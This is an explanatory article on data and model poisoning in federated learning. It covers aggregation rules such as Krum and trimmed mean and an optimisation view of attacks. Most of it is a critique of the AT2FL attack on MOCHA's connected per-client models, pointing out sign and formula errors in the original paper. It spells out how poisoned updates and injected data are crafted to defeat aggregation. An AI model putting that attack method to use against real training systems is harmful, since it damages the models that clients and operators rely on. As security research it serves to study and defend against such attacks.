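# Poisoning attacks on federated learning that account for device, participation and communication limits

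## What is federated learning, and which limits of the system matter to an attacker?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. A central server sends the current model to the participants, called clients, which may be phones, hospitals or banks. Each client trains the model on its own data and returns only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new model, and the cycle, called a round, repeats.

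Brendan McMahan and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists later uses, including predicting the next word on Google's Gboard keyboard, recognizing the phrase "Hey Siri" on Apple devices, and detecting money laundering at the Chinese bank WeBank.

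The main reason for this arrangement is privacy, since the raw data never leaves its owner. But this also means the server cannot check the data used to produce an update. An attacker who controls some of the clients can damage the shared model by training them on false data or having them send false updates. This is called poisoning, and the clients they control are called compromised clients ("Byzantine" in the theory papers). How well poisoning works depends partly on the limits of the system. For example, a compromised phone may join one round in a thousand, or finish its work after the server has stopped waiting.

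### One round of federated averaging

Most systems combine updates by federated averaging, the algorithm of the 2016 paper and still the most widely used one according to a survey by Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues (2025), *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*. A round has five steps in the account that Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, give of it. The server selects some clients from those that are eligible at the moment, for instance phones that are idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi. These clients download the model. Each runs a number of training steps on its own data. The server then collects the updates, and may drop stragglers (clients that finish later than the others) once enough have reported. Finally it changes the model by the weighted average of what it received:

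$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\sum_{i\in S_t} p_i\,\Delta_i}{\sum_{i\in S_t} p_i}$$

Here $w_t$ stands for the model's parameters at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the set of clients that take part, $\Delta_i$ for the update from client $i$, and $p_i$ for that client's weight, normally the size of its dataset.

In a simple example, three clients train a model with a single parameter, currently 2.00. Client A has 100 training examples and sends an update of +0.50. Client B has 300 and sends +0.30. Client C has 600 and sends +0.20. The weighted average is (50 + 90 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.26, so the parameter moves to 2.26. If C is offline, the server averages over only the 400 examples of A and B, which gives (50 + 90) / 400 = 0.35, and the parameter moves to 2.35.

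Suppose an attacker controls A and wants the parameter to fall by 1.00. With all three clients present, A must send −12.10, because (−1,210 + 90 + 120) / 1,000 = −1.00. With C offline, −4.90 is enough, since A's share of the weight rises from 10% to 25%. The attacker cannot affect the parameter in a round without A.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that a single compromised client can make the combined result equal any vector the attacker chooses, whatever fixed weights the server uses. The client must take part in the round, face no cap on the size of its update, and know what every other client is sending. If it has to guess the weighted sum of the other clients' updates, the result misses the target by exactly the error in the guess.

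### Millions of phones, or a dozen hospitals

Cross-device training runs on very many small machines, up to ten billion in a comparison by Avent and colleagues. Only a fraction of them are available at any time, often in a daily rhythm, and at least 5% of those that start a round are expected to drop out. The server does not address devices individually, and each device will probably take part only once in training a given model. Cross-silo training typically involves 2 to 100 organisations. They are almost always available, usually take part in every round, and can carry information from one round to the next.

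One compromised phone among hundreds of millions has almost no effect. One compromised hospital out of ten takes part in every round, so the attacker sees each new version of the model and can adjust the poison as training goes on. In the cross-device setting, the attacker sees the model only when the server selects a compromised client, and works from an outdated copy in between. Hospitals and banks are presumably harder to compromise than phones, but that does not change the mathematics of the attack.

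### What the attacker changes, and for what purpose

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training data on compromised clients, and the clients' unmodified software turns this data into updates. Label flipping is the standard example. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a client with ten classes relabels class 0 as 9, class 1 as 8, and so on. In model poisoning, the attacker breaks into the client's software and writes the update directly. The crudest variants reverse the sign of an honest update or replace it with random numbers. The Little Is Enough attack instead takes the average of the honest updates that the attacker can see and shifts each parameter by a small multiple of the spread among those updates, so that the forged update looks ordinary.

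Model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, because every data-poisoning attack ends in a changed update. The reverse is not generally true. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this with the function max(x, y), whose slope with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No choice of data will make a client compute a slope of 7, but a model poisoner can write 7 into the update. However, data poisoning doesn't require breaking into the software, so an attacker can probably manage it on more clients.

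The two kinds of attack also need different defences. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a cap on how much data each client may contribute works well against data poisoning, because larger amounts of mislabelled data produce larger updates. However, the cap also discards honest data from clients that have a lot of it. It doesn't stop an attacker who constructs a false update without using any data. To defend against that, the server needs an aggregation rule that tolerates false updates.

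Attacks differ in purpose as well as in means. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general. A backdoor attack makes the model err only on inputs that the attacker chooses. In an example from Avent and colleagues, the poisoned model classifies green cars as birds and handles everything else correctly. An operator who knows what overall accuracy to expect can notice an untargeted attack, but Shejwalkar and colleagues doubt that operators know this, and think a loss of a few percentage points could go unnoticed for a long time. A backdoor barely changes overall accuracy, and defences designed for untargeted attacks often miss it. Most defences against backdoors need access to the training data, to a clean sample resembling it, or to the whole training process, and a federated server may have none of these.

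### How the server combines updates

An aggregation rule is the server's method of turning many updates into one. Five of them recur in the literature on poisoning.

The *average* is the rule described above. *Norm bounding* shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit before averaging, where length is the square root of the sum of the update's squared entries. The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value among the clients for each parameter. The *trimmed mean* drops the *f* largest and *f* smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest, where *f* is the number of compromised clients the server expects in the round.

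*Krum*, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, compares whole updates. In a round with *n* clients, it scores each update by summing the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours. The server uses the update with the lowest score and ignores the others. The proof of Krum's resilience requires *n* to exceed 2*f* + 2, so it covers even one compromised client only if the round has at least five clients. A variant, *Multi-Krum*, averages several low-scoring updates.

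To compare the rules, we add two clients to the example and give all five equal weight. The four honest clients send 0.20, 0.28, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.295, and client A sends −12.10 as before. The table shows the result of each rule with a norm limit of 0.50 and one expected attacker. It also gives two results from Shejwalkar and colleagues that show each rule's drawbacks. The first is the accuracy, without any attack, of a model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 clients whose data differ. The second is how the server's work grows with the number of parameters *d* and of clients *n*.

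| Rule | Result in the example | Accuracy without attack | Server's work grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | −2.18 | 86.6% | *d* |
| Norm bounding | 0.14 | 86.6% | *d* |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.28 | 84.2% | *d n* log *n* |
| Trimmed mean | 0.26 | 86.6% | *d n* log *n* |
| Krum | 0.28 | 46.9% | *d n*² |
| Multi-Krum (averaging four) | 0.295 | 86.2% | *d n*² |

Krum's 46.9% is a very poor result for a system that may not be under attack. It comes from discarding all but one update when the clients' data differ.

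The table makes the defences look too strong in one respect, because −12.10 is an easy outlier for a server to filter. If A sends 0.21 instead, the value is close to 0.20 and not far from 0.28, so it has the lowest Krum score of the five and Krum selects it. The attacker then determines the whole round's update, but only within the range of the honest ones. This does little damage with a single parameter, but a neural network has millions, and small shifts in many of them can add up, which is the idea behind Little Is Enough.

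No aggregation rule can close this gap completely. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures a rule by its worst-case error, which is the squared distance between its result and the honest average, divided by the variance of the honest updates. When *f* of *n* clients are compromised, this ratio is at least *f* / (*n* − 2*f*) for every rule. With one compromised client in five, the minimum is 1/3, and in the example just given Krum's choice of 0.21 produces a ratio of about 1.4. An attacker can hide more easily when the honest updates differ more, and in federated learning they differ a lot because clients hold different data. The minimum also depends on how many compromised clients are in the *round*. With ten clients, it is 0.125 if one is compromised and 2 if four are, and no guarantee is possible if five are.

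The same paper contains the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, nine years after its introduction. Older guarantees are also doubtful for federated learning, because Blanchard and colleagues assume that honest updates come from one common distribution, which federated data generally violates. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all need to compare individual updates, but many systems protect privacy with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. Perhaps for such reasons, few platforms have adopted these rules. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists fourteen platforms, of which three offer Krum or something similar.

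### The attack as an optimisation problem

Most of the stronger attacks begin from a mathematical statement of what the attacker wants. In its generic form the attacker looks for the poison that does the most harm, given that the victim will train on it:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; L_{\text{victim}}\big(w^*(P)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*(P)\in\arg\min_{w} L_{\text{train}}(w;\,D\cup P)$$

$P$ is the poison, $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of poisons within the attacker's reach, for example those with at most 50 false examples on each compromised client, and $D$ is the clean data. In the second part, the victim's training finds the parameters $w^*(P)$ that minimise its loss on clean and poisoned data together. In the first part, the attacker chooses $P$ to make the loss of those parameters on the victim's own clean data as high as possible. For a backdoor, the attacker instead minimises the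 loss on the chosen inputs with the chosen wrong labels, while keeping accuracy high elsewhere.

This is a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraint is itself an optimisation problem. Such problems are hard because, to evaluate a candidate poison, the attacker has to know what model the victim would learn from it, which in principle means repeating the training for every candidate. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Federated Machine Learning* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2020) poses the problem in this form for a federated system, and its method, AT2FL, is one way to approximate a solution.

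The generic form leaves out almost everything that is peculiar to federated learning. A real server never reaches the exact minimum. It runs a finite number of rounds, each with whichever clients happen to be there. A more faithful version replaces the minimisation by the rounds themselves:

$$\max_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}\,\big[L_{\text{victim}}(w_T)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad w_{t+1}=w_t+A\Big(\big\{\,C\big(\Delta_i(w_{t-s_i},P)\big): i\in S_t\big\}\Big)$$

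$A$ is the aggregation rule, $T$ the number of rounds, and $C$ the compression that a client applies to its update before sending it. The staleness $s_i$ is how many versions out of date the model was when client $i$ started work. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the random choice of clients. The poison affects only the updates of compromised clients. In model poisoning, $P$ is the set of false updates.

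Many attacks avoid this calculation by optimizing for a single round. Shejwalkar and colleagues, for instance, choose the false update that moves the server's combined result as far as possible from the honest average, which doesn't require simulating future training. But this method uses distance as a proxy for harm, and a large shift in one round need not raise the loss many rounds later.

### Five limits and the quantities they change

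**Partial participation** means that the server uses only some of the clients in each round, which changes $S_t$. If the attacker controls a fraction *q* of all clients and the server draws *n* at random, a round contains *qn* compromised clients on average, but the actual number varies and may be zero. Chen and colleagues object that many attack papers put a fixed number of compromised clients in every round, a regular presence that the attacker would not have under random selection.

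**The number of rounds**, $T$, limits how often the attacker can act. It also determines how much honest training follows the last poisoned update and may undo it. The operator can reduce $T$ to some extent by having clients train more in each round. In the 2016 experiments, federated averaging reached 85% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2,000 rounds, while ordinary training, with one exchange after every small step, needed 99,000. Fewer rounds give the attacker fewer opportunities, but each update then includes more local training and may move the model further.

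Clients also differ in computing speed, memory and availability, and this **device heterogeneity** can make an attacker's update late. If the server works to a deadline, as in the model of Chen and colleagues, it leaves late updates out of the sum, so the poison has no effect in that round. If the server accepts late updates, the poisoned update enters with a staleness $s_i$ above zero, and the attacker has computed it against an outdated model. Some model-poisoning attacks need the honest clients' updates, so the attacker has to wait for the slowest of those clients before starting and is more likely to miss a deadline.

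**Message size** determines $C$. To save bandwidth, clients may send only some entries of an update or round each entry to a few bits. The aggregation rule then receives a reduced version of the attacker's update, so a poison that relies on tiny changes to every parameter must still work after the reduction.

**The attacker's own computing power**, unlike the other four limits, does not affect the victim's training. It limits how many candidates for $P$ the attacker can try and how many future rounds the attacker can simulate, and so how close the search comes to the true maximum. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Threats and Defenses in Federated Learning Life Cycle*, count computing resources as part of an attacker's capacity and note that they may be those of an average client or practically unlimited. If the attacker runs the computation on the compromised phone itself, extra computation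 causes extra delay, and the attack may fail because the phone's update misses the deadline.

The operator sets several of these limits for reasons unrelated to security. Wang and colleagues name three common ways to reduce communication: more local training between exchanges, compressed messages, and fewer clients per round. Each changes one of the attacker's quantities, $T$, $C$ or $S_t$.

An attack is "systems-aware" when its optimiser accounts for such limits from the start. Sun and colleagues used the term for AT2FL because, in their view, existing methods for the bilevel problem could not cope with high communication overhead and stragglers. An optimiser that ignores these limits treats every client as always present, equally fast and reachable with no communication overhead. In the notation above, $S_t$ contains every client, $s_i$ is zero and $C$ has no effect. The poison it finds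 may be optimal for conditions that no real system meets.

However, the word has two meanings. It can mean that an attacker can *compute* the poison despite slow devices and communication limits, or that the poison can still *do harm* when most compromised clients are absent and many updates arrive late or cut down. An optimiser may meet the first condition even if its design assumes that every compromised client contributes in every round.

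## How does the AT2FL attack compute poisoned data across connected devices?

AT2FL, short for "Attack on Federated Learning", targets federated learning systems in which the server trains a separate model for each client and lets the models influence one another. An attacker can then damage the model of a client they cannot reach by poisoning the data of another client whose model is connected to it. AT2FL searches for the false data that do the most harm through these connections.

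### One model per client

When clients' data differ a lot, one model may suit none of them. People walk and sit differently, for example, so a phone that recognises these activities from its motion sensors benefits from a model of its own. But a single phone may hold too little data to train a good one. Smith, Chiang and colleagues (2017), in *Federated Multi-Task Learning*, proposed a compromise. They fit one model per client and add a term that connects the models, so that similar clients can learn from each other:

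$$\min_{W,\Omega}\;\sum_{t=1}^{m}\sum_{i=1}^{n_t}\ell_t\big(w_t^\top x_t^i,\,y_t^i\big)+\lambda_1\,\mathrm{tr}\big(W\Omega W^\top\big)+\lambda_2\|W\|_F^2$$

There are $m$ clients. Client $t$ has $n_t$ examples, each with features $x$ and a label $y$. Its linear model has weights $w_t$ and predicts $w_t^\top x$. The matrix $W$ collects the weights of all clients. The first term of the objective is the ordinary loss on all clients' data, and the last term keeps the weights small.

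The middle term connects the clients. It is the sum, over all pairs of clients, of $\Omega(s,t)$ times the dot product of $w_s$ and $w_t$, where $\Omega$ is the $m \times m$ relationship matrix. If there are two clients and $\Omega$ has 0.5 on its diagonal and −0.5 elsewhere, the middle term is proportional to the squared distance between the two models, so training makes them more similar. In this formula, similar clients have a negative entry in $\Omega$.

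Smith and colleagues use a different convention in their experiments, and the difference matters for AT2FL. Their $\Omega$ is a covariance matrix, which records how the clients' weights vary together. Two similar clients have a positive entry, and the formula uses $\Omega^{-1}$ in place of $\Omega$. They took this version from *A Convex Formulation for Learning Task Relationships in Multi-Task Learning* (2012), which also requires the diagonal entries to sum to 1.

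Connecting the models improved accuracy. On motion data from the phones of 30 people, the error rate was 2.23% with one shared model, 1.34% with separate models, and 0.46% with connected ones. With 23 roadside sensors that classify passing vehicles, the error rates were 13.4%, 7.81% and 6.59%, in the same order. However, the method requires convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global one, so it excludes deep neural networks.

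### How MOCHA trains connected models

Smith and colleagues' training method, MOCHA, alternates between two steps. In one, the server holds $W$ fixed and updates $\Omega$ on its own, since $\Omega$ depends only on the weights and not on the clients' data. In the other, $\Omega$ stays fixed while the clients and the server improve $W$ together over several rounds.

To improve $W$, MOCHA works with the "dual" form of the problem. Each training example receives a number $\alpha$, its dual variable, which measures how strongly the example pulls on the models. With squared error as the loss, $\alpha$ ends up at twice the gap between the example's label and the model's prediction. Client $t$ multiplies each of its examples by its $\alpha$ and adds them up to get a vector $v_t$. The server then calculates every client's weights from all of these vectors:

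$$w_t = c\sum_{s=1}^{m} M(t,s)\,v_s,\qquad M=\Big(\Omega+\tfrac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1}I\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $c$ is a positive constant that depends on the scaling of the problem, and $I$ is the identity matrix. $M(t,s)$ determines how strongly the data of client $s$ affect the model of client $t$. For the two clients above, with $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, $M$ has 0.75 on its diagonal and 0.25 elsewhere. A change in one client's vector moves the other client's model a third as far as it moves that client's own model.

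MOCHA copes with slow networks by keeping messages small and letting clients do a lot of local work before sending anything. A client sends the server only the change in its vector, which has one entry per feature, regardless of how many examples the client holds. In simulations where communication was up to a thousand times slower than computation, MOCHA still performed well, while methods that exchange a message after each small batch of examples slowed down.

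MOCHA handles stragglers by letting each client improve its part of the problem as far as its battery, processor and connection allow before a deadline set by the server. The share of the possible improvement that a client leaves undone is called $\theta$. It is 0 for an exact solution and 1 if the client sends nothing. CoCoA, the earlier method that MOCHA extends, requires the same $\theta$ from all clients, so the others wait for the client with the hardest problem.

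Smith and colleagues prove that MOCHA converges as long as every client has some chance of responding in each round. For smooth losses, the number of rounds in their guarantee is proportional to $1/(1-\bar\Theta)$, where $\bar\Theta = p + (1-p)\,\Theta$, $p$ is the largest probability that a client drops out of a round, and $\Theta$ is the largest average $\theta$ among clients that respond. If responding clients leave half of the improvement undone ($\Theta = 0.5$), $1/(1-\bar\Theta)$ is 2 without dropouts and 4 if each client misses half of the rounds ($p = 0.5$), so training may need twice as many rounds. The guarantee fails if one client never responds, and in the experiments MOCHA then converged to a wrong solution.

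MOCHA's server calls on every client in every round, though clients may miss some. Each client must also store its $\alpha$ values from one round to the next. Hospitals can do this, but it is unrealistic in cross-device training, where a phone may take part only once. The survey *Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2023) overstates the participation requirement when it calls MOCHA impractical because all clients have to take part in each iteration.

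### The attack problem and its three forms

In *Data Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, Zhao, An and colleagues (2018) poisoned connected models both directly and through related tasks, but all the data were in one place. Sun and colleagues adapted the idea to data spread over many clients, with a training procedure based on MOCHA.

They distinguish *target clients*, whose models the attacker wants to damage, from compromised clients, into whose data the attacker can inject false examples. The injected data $\hat D_s$ on the compromised clients should make the targets' loss on their clean data $D_t$ as large as possible:

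$$\max_{\{\hat D_s:\,s\in\mathcal N_{\text{sou}}\}}\;\sum_{t\in\mathcal N_{\text{tar}}}\mathcal L_t(D_t,w_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad (W,\Omega,\alpha)\in\arg\min\Big[\lambda_1\mathcal R^*(X\alpha)+\sum_{\ell=1}^{m}\frac{\mathcal L^*_\ell(D_\ell\cup\hat D_\ell)}{n_\ell+\hat n_\ell}\Big]$$

$\mathcal N_{\text{sou}}$ is the set of compromised clients and $\mathcal N_{\text{tar}}$ is the set of targets. The lower problem is the dual form of MOCHA's training problem, with $\hat n_\ell$ injected examples added to client $\ell$'s $n_\ell$ clean ones. The starred symbols are the dual versions of the loss and of the terms that contain $\Omega$ and the size of the weights.

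Sun and colleagues describe three forms of the attack:

- In a **direct attack**, the compromised clients are the targets. For example, an attacker feeds counterfeit sensor readings to the phones whose models they want to ruin.
- In an **indirect attack**, no target is compromised. The poison can only reach the targets through the connections between models. Sun and colleagues mention e-commerce companies that jointly train models to predict purchases. An attacker who controls user accounts at one company could harm the predictions of another.
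- In a **hybrid attack**, the attacker poisons some targets and some other clients. In the experiments, Sun and colleagues chose the compromised clients at random from all clients.

The problem above makes one correction to the paper, replacing the intersection $D_\ell\cap\hat D_\ell$ in equation 3 with the union $D_\ell\cup\hat D_\ell$. With the intersection, training would use only examples that are both clean and injected, and there are normally none. The paper's text describes a training set with both kinds of data, and equation 8 has the union, so the intersection is a misprint with no consequences.

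A larger omission is that Sun and colleagues state no restriction on the relationship matrix $\Omega$, which is learned during training. With the formula they use, a matrix of zeros would be an optimal $\Omega$, and the clients would have no connection at all. Liu, Pan and Ho (2016), in *Distributed Multi-Task Relationship Learning*, train a similar system and prevent this by requiring the diagonal of $\Omega^{-1}$ to sum to 1. Sun and colleagues presumably had a similar restriction in mind, because they later write of fixing $\Omega$ to remove "the constraints".

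### The algorithm step by step

AT2FL changes the poisoned data a little after each step of training, instead of repeating the whole training for every candidate poison. It starts from random injected examples and repeats four steps.

1. **Local training.** Each client picks one of its clean examples at random and adjusts that example's $\alpha$ to improve the dual objective. A compromised client does the same for one injected example.
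2. **Refreshing the models.** The server recalculates $W$ and $\Omega$ from the latest $\alpha$ values.
3. **Gradient ascent.** For each injected example $\hat x$, the attacker calculates the gradient of the targets' loss, which is the direction of change in $\hat x$ that increases the loss fastest. The example moves in that direction by a step of size $\eta$ times the gradient.
4. **Projection.** If the length of the changed example exceeds a limit $r$, the attacker shrinks it to length $r$. The example thus stays within a "norm ball", the set of all points no further than $r$ from zero.

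In symbols, the last two steps are

$$\hat x_s^i\;\leftarrow\;\mathrm{Proj}_{\|x\|\le r}\Big(\hat x_s^i+\eta\,\nabla_{\hat x_s^i}\sum_{t\in\mathcal N_{\text{tar}}}\mathcal L_t(D_t,w_t)\Big)$$

The attack changes only the features of the injected examples and keeps their initial labels, which simplifies the search but limits the attacker's options. Projection limits the size of the false data by keeping each example inside a ball, but a point inside the ball need not resemble any real sensor reading.

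The printed formula for the first step also seems to contain a slip. With squared error, the objective that Sun and colleagues give just before the formula implies that the adjustment to an example's $\alpha$ should depend on the client's current prediction, $w_\ell^\top x$. They instead print $x^\top x\,\alpha$, the prediction of a model built from that one example alone. Clients following the printed formula would calculate their adjustments without using their other data or the other clients' models.

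### Deriving the gradient

The third step needs to relate an injected example on client $s$ to the loss of target $t$. The two meet only in the target's weights, so the chain rule splits the gradient into two factors:

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s^i}\mathcal L_t=\nabla_{w_t}\mathcal L_t\cdot\nabla_{\hat x_s^i}w_t$$

The first factor comes from the loss. For squared error on the target's example $(x_t^j,y_t^j)$ it is $2(w_t^\top x_t^j-y_t^j)\,x_t^j$. The second follows from MOCHA's formula for the weights. The injected example enters the vector $v_s$ as $\hat\alpha_s^i\hat x_s^i$, and the server multiplies $v_s$ by $c\,M(t,s)$ when it calculates $w_t$. With $\Omega$ and all dual variables held fixed, the gradient is therefore

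$$\nabla_{\hat x_s^i}\mathcal L_t=2c\,\big(w_t^\top x_t^j-y_t^j\big)\,x_t^j\;\hat\alpha_s^i\,M(t,s)$$

Sun and colleagues print a different result:

$$\nabla_{\hat x_s^i}\mathcal L_t=2\,\big(w_t^\top x_t^j-y_t^j\big)\,x_t^j\;\Delta\hat\alpha_s^i\,\Omega(t,s)$$

They leave out $c$, which is harmless because $c$ only rescales the step. But they also have $\Omega$ where the derivation gives $M$, and $\Delta\hat\alpha$ (the latest change in the dual variable) where it gives $\hat\alpha$ itself.

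The paper defines $M$ as the inverse of $\Omega$ plus a multiple of the identity matrix. With two clients, $M(t,s)$ always has the opposite sign to $\Omega(t,s)$, so the printed formula moves the poisoned data in the direction that lowers the target's loss, although the attack is meant to raise it.

With three clients, the printed gradient can also omit an indirect route for the poison. Suppose client 2 resembles both client 1 and client 3, and $\Omega$ has a zero for the pair 1 and 3. If the diagonal of $\Omega$ is 1, 2, 1, its entries for the other two pairs are −1, and $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2$, then $M(1,3)$ is 0.125, half of $M(1,2)$. Poison on client 3 therefore reaches client 1 through client 2, but the printed gradient for this attack is zero.

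Sun and colleagues probably mixed the two conventions for $\Omega$. They call it a correlation matrix when they plot it, and they interpret high values as meaning that clients are closely related. This fits the covariance convention, in which $\Omega(t,s)$ is a reasonable stand-in for $M(t,s)$. Under that convention, the training formula at the start of their paper should contain $\Omega^{-1}$. Liu and colleagues keep the two apart by writing $\Omega$ in the training problem and using entries of $\Omega^{-1}$ to calculate the weights.

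The use of $\Delta\hat\alpha$ may come from a similar source. In the method of Liu and colleagues, the server updates the weights in each round by adding the latest changes, so the change in $w_t$ during one round contains $\Delta\hat\alpha$, but the weights themselves contain the whole of $\hat\alpha$, accumulated over all rounds so far. $\Delta\hat\alpha$ equals $\hat\alpha$ only at the first adjustment from zero. As training converges, $\Delta\hat\alpha$ and the printed gradient shrink towards zero, even if the injected example still strongly influences the target. If a late adjustment reduces a positive $\hat\alpha$, $\Delta\hat\alpha$ is negative and the poison moves in the wrong direction.

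Sun and colleagues use the hinge loss, $\max(0,\,1-y\,w^\top x)$, for the three classification datasets among the four in their experiments. The derivative of this loss with respect to $w$ is $-yx$ when the loss is above zero, and zero otherwise. They print $yx$ in all cases, which is another sign error. For two clients, this sign error cancels the error from using $\Omega$ in place of $M$ if $\Omega$ has the same meaning as in their training formula, but not if it follows the covariance convention.

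So the printed formulas do not give the gradient of the stated problem, and nobody can reproduce AT2FL reliably from them. The software behind the experiments probably differs from the paper, because the optimised poison did more damage on average than random false data in every comparison, and a gradient with the wrong sign would be unlikely to do that. But the paper doesn't show which gradient produced the results, and its claim to have computed "optimal" attacks lacks support. Someone who tests a defence against the printed formulas may overestimate the system's safety. This risk is greatest for indirect attacks, because in a direct attack on one client the relevant entries, $\Omega(t,t)$ and $M(t,t)$, are positive under either convention.

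Even the corrected gradient is only an approximation, because it holds the dual variables fixed, whereas a client that trains on a changed example will also change the example's $\alpha$. For example, a client might have a single example with one feature $\hat x$ and the label 1, train with squared error, and have a weight equal to half of its vector $v = \hat\alpha\hat x$. At $\hat x = 1$, training gives $\hat\alpha = 1$ and $v = 1$. If $\hat\alpha$ stayed fixed, doubling the feature would double $v$ to 2. But after retraining, $\hat\alpha$ drops to 0.4 because the client can now fit the example with a smaller weight, and $v$ drops to 0.8, which makes the poison weaker. AT2FL updates the dual variables in the next iteration, but its gradient does not account for this change in advance.

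### An example with two clients and one feature

A small example shows how the connection between clients limits an indirect attack. The target has one training example with feature 1 and label 1, and its model currently has the weight 0.5. The prediction is then 0.5, the residual (prediction minus label) is −0.5, and the loss is 0.25. The attacker controls a different client with one injected example, whose latest dual increment is 0.4. If the coupling between the clients is 0.3, the printed formula gives

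$$2\times(-0.5)\times1\times0.4\times0.3=-0.12$$

With a coupling of 0.03, the gradient is −0.012. Because the gradient is negative, the attacker should lower the injected feature, which lowers the target's weight and moves its prediction further from the label.

When the coupling is weaker, the gradient shrinks in proportion, but the damage can shrink faster. Suppose the coupling correctly describes the effect of the injected data on the target's weight, the dual variable is also 0.4, and $c$ is 1. With a step size of 1 and a coupling of 0.3, the injected feature falls by 0.12. The target's weight then falls by 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.0144, and its loss rises by about 0.0146. With a coupling of 0.03, the feature falls by 0.012, and each unit of change in the feature has a tenth of the effect on the weight, so the loss rises by about 0.00014, a hundredth as much.

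An attacker can compensate for this with larger steps. Sun and colleagues set the step size to 100 in their main experiments. If the injected feature starts at 0 and the limit $r$ is 1, both gradient steps overshoot the limit at that size, and projection puts the feature at −1 in both cases. The loss rises by 0.134 with the stronger coupling and by 0.012 with the weaker one, so the ratio is now about eleven to one. No step size can close the remaining gap, because the feature is already at the edge of the norm ball.

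With such large steps, the gradient's sign matters far more than its exact size. The table shows how calculating through $M$ affects the gradient. The diagonal entries of $\Omega$ are 0.5, $\lambda_1$ equals $\lambda_2$, and the dual variable is 0.4 in every row.

| Calculation | Ω(t,s) = 0.3 | Ω(t,s) = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| Formula as printed | −0.12 | −0.012 |
| Through M, with Ω as a covariance matrix | −0.056 | −0.0053 |
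| Through M, with Ω as in the training formula | +0.056 | +0.0053 |

If $\Omega$ is a covariance matrix, the printed formula gives a gradient with the right sign but about twice the correct size. If $\Omega$ means what it does in the training formula, a positive entry indicates that the clients' models repel each other. In that case, the attacker should raise the injected feature, but following the printed formula would lower it.

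In all three rows, a connection about ten times weaker gives a gradient about ten times smaller. So despite the errors, the paper is right that indirect attacks vary in strength because some clients are more closely related than others.

### Where AT2FL saves communication

The largest saving in communication comes from MOCHA, in which each client sends the server a vector $v_t$ instead of its data. One dataset in the experiments has 19,537 endoscopy images from six simulated clinics, with 128 features per image. A clinic holds about 3,260 images on average, so sending its data would take roughly 417,000 numbers, compared with 128 for $v_t$. Honest clients also send these vectors in normal training, and the attack does not change this part of the system.

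AT2FL's own contribution is to combine training the victims' models with the search for poisoned data. It improves the injected examples after every iteration, without retraining the models from scratch to evaluate each candidate. It also treats the relationship matrix $\Omega$ as a constant in the gradient, which makes the gradient less accurate but spares the attacker from calculating how each injected example would change $\Omega$.

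As described, AT2FL does less local work between messages than MOCHA, whose clients can process many examples before communicating. Each AT2FL client adjusts one clean example and at most one injected example before the server updates the models. At that rate, a clinic would need more than 3,000 rounds to go through its images once. Sun and colleagues report convergence after a few iterations, so their software presumably does more local work than the text describes.

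Refreshing $\Omega$ requires little communication. In Liu and colleagues' system, the server then sends each client a single number, and most of the communication comes from the repeated exchanges that update $W$. But refreshing $\Omega$ also requires a matrix decomposition that takes a lot of computation when there are many clients. MOCHA does this once after a series of rounds, while AT2FL does it in every iteration.

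Sun and colleagues also list stragglers among the problems their method solves, but Algorithm 1, which sets out the whole procedure, has no step for handling them. It visits all $m$ clients in every iteration, with no deadline, no counterpart to MOCHA's $\theta$, and no provision for a client that fails to respond. AT2FL is thus "systems-aware" only in the sense that an attacker can compute the poison with short messages. Its optimiser does not account for whether the poison will still work when clients are late or absent.

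### What the attacker has to know

The gradient formula contains the target's data, the target's current weights, the influence $M(t,s)$ and the injected example's dual variable. In an ordinary system of this kind, a compromised client would have access to the following:

| Quantity | Direct attack on one client | Indirect attack |
|---|---|---|
| Dual variable of the injected example | Yes | Yes |
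| Target's data and labels | Yes, stored on the compromised client | No, stored only on the target |
| Target's current weights | Yes, the server sends them | No, the server sends them only to the target |
| Influence $M(t,s)$ | Roughly, from the one number the server sends | No, only the server has it |

A direct attack is therefore realistic for someone who controls the target device. An indirect attack is much harder to justify, because the attacker by definition cannot reach the target, yet the formula requires the target's individual training examples, which federated learning is designed to keep private.

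An attacker with copies of everyone's data could simulate the whole federation on one computer and inject the poisoned data later. No messages would need to cross the network during the calculation, so a method that reduces communication would have no particular advantage. An attacker who computes the poisoned data during live training would benefit from short messages, but would need information that the system doesn't send them.

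Between these extremes, an attacker might use data that resemble the target's and train a substitute for its model. With a single target, they would not need the exact value of $M(t,s)$, because an error in its size only rescales the step. A guess that the two clients are similar may be enough. With several targets, the attacker would also need to know how strongly each is connected to the compromised clients, because a change that harms one target may benefit another.

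The formula also limits AT2FL to linear models with MOCHA's dual variables. For the endoscopy data, Sun and colleagues extracted the 128 features with a fixed neural network and attacked only the linear models trained on those features. In the master's thesis *Attack Strategies and Robustness Certification in Decentralized FMTL Systems*, Wang (2025) had to redesign AT2FL to run it in a system of connected neural networks without a server.

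### Defences and their price

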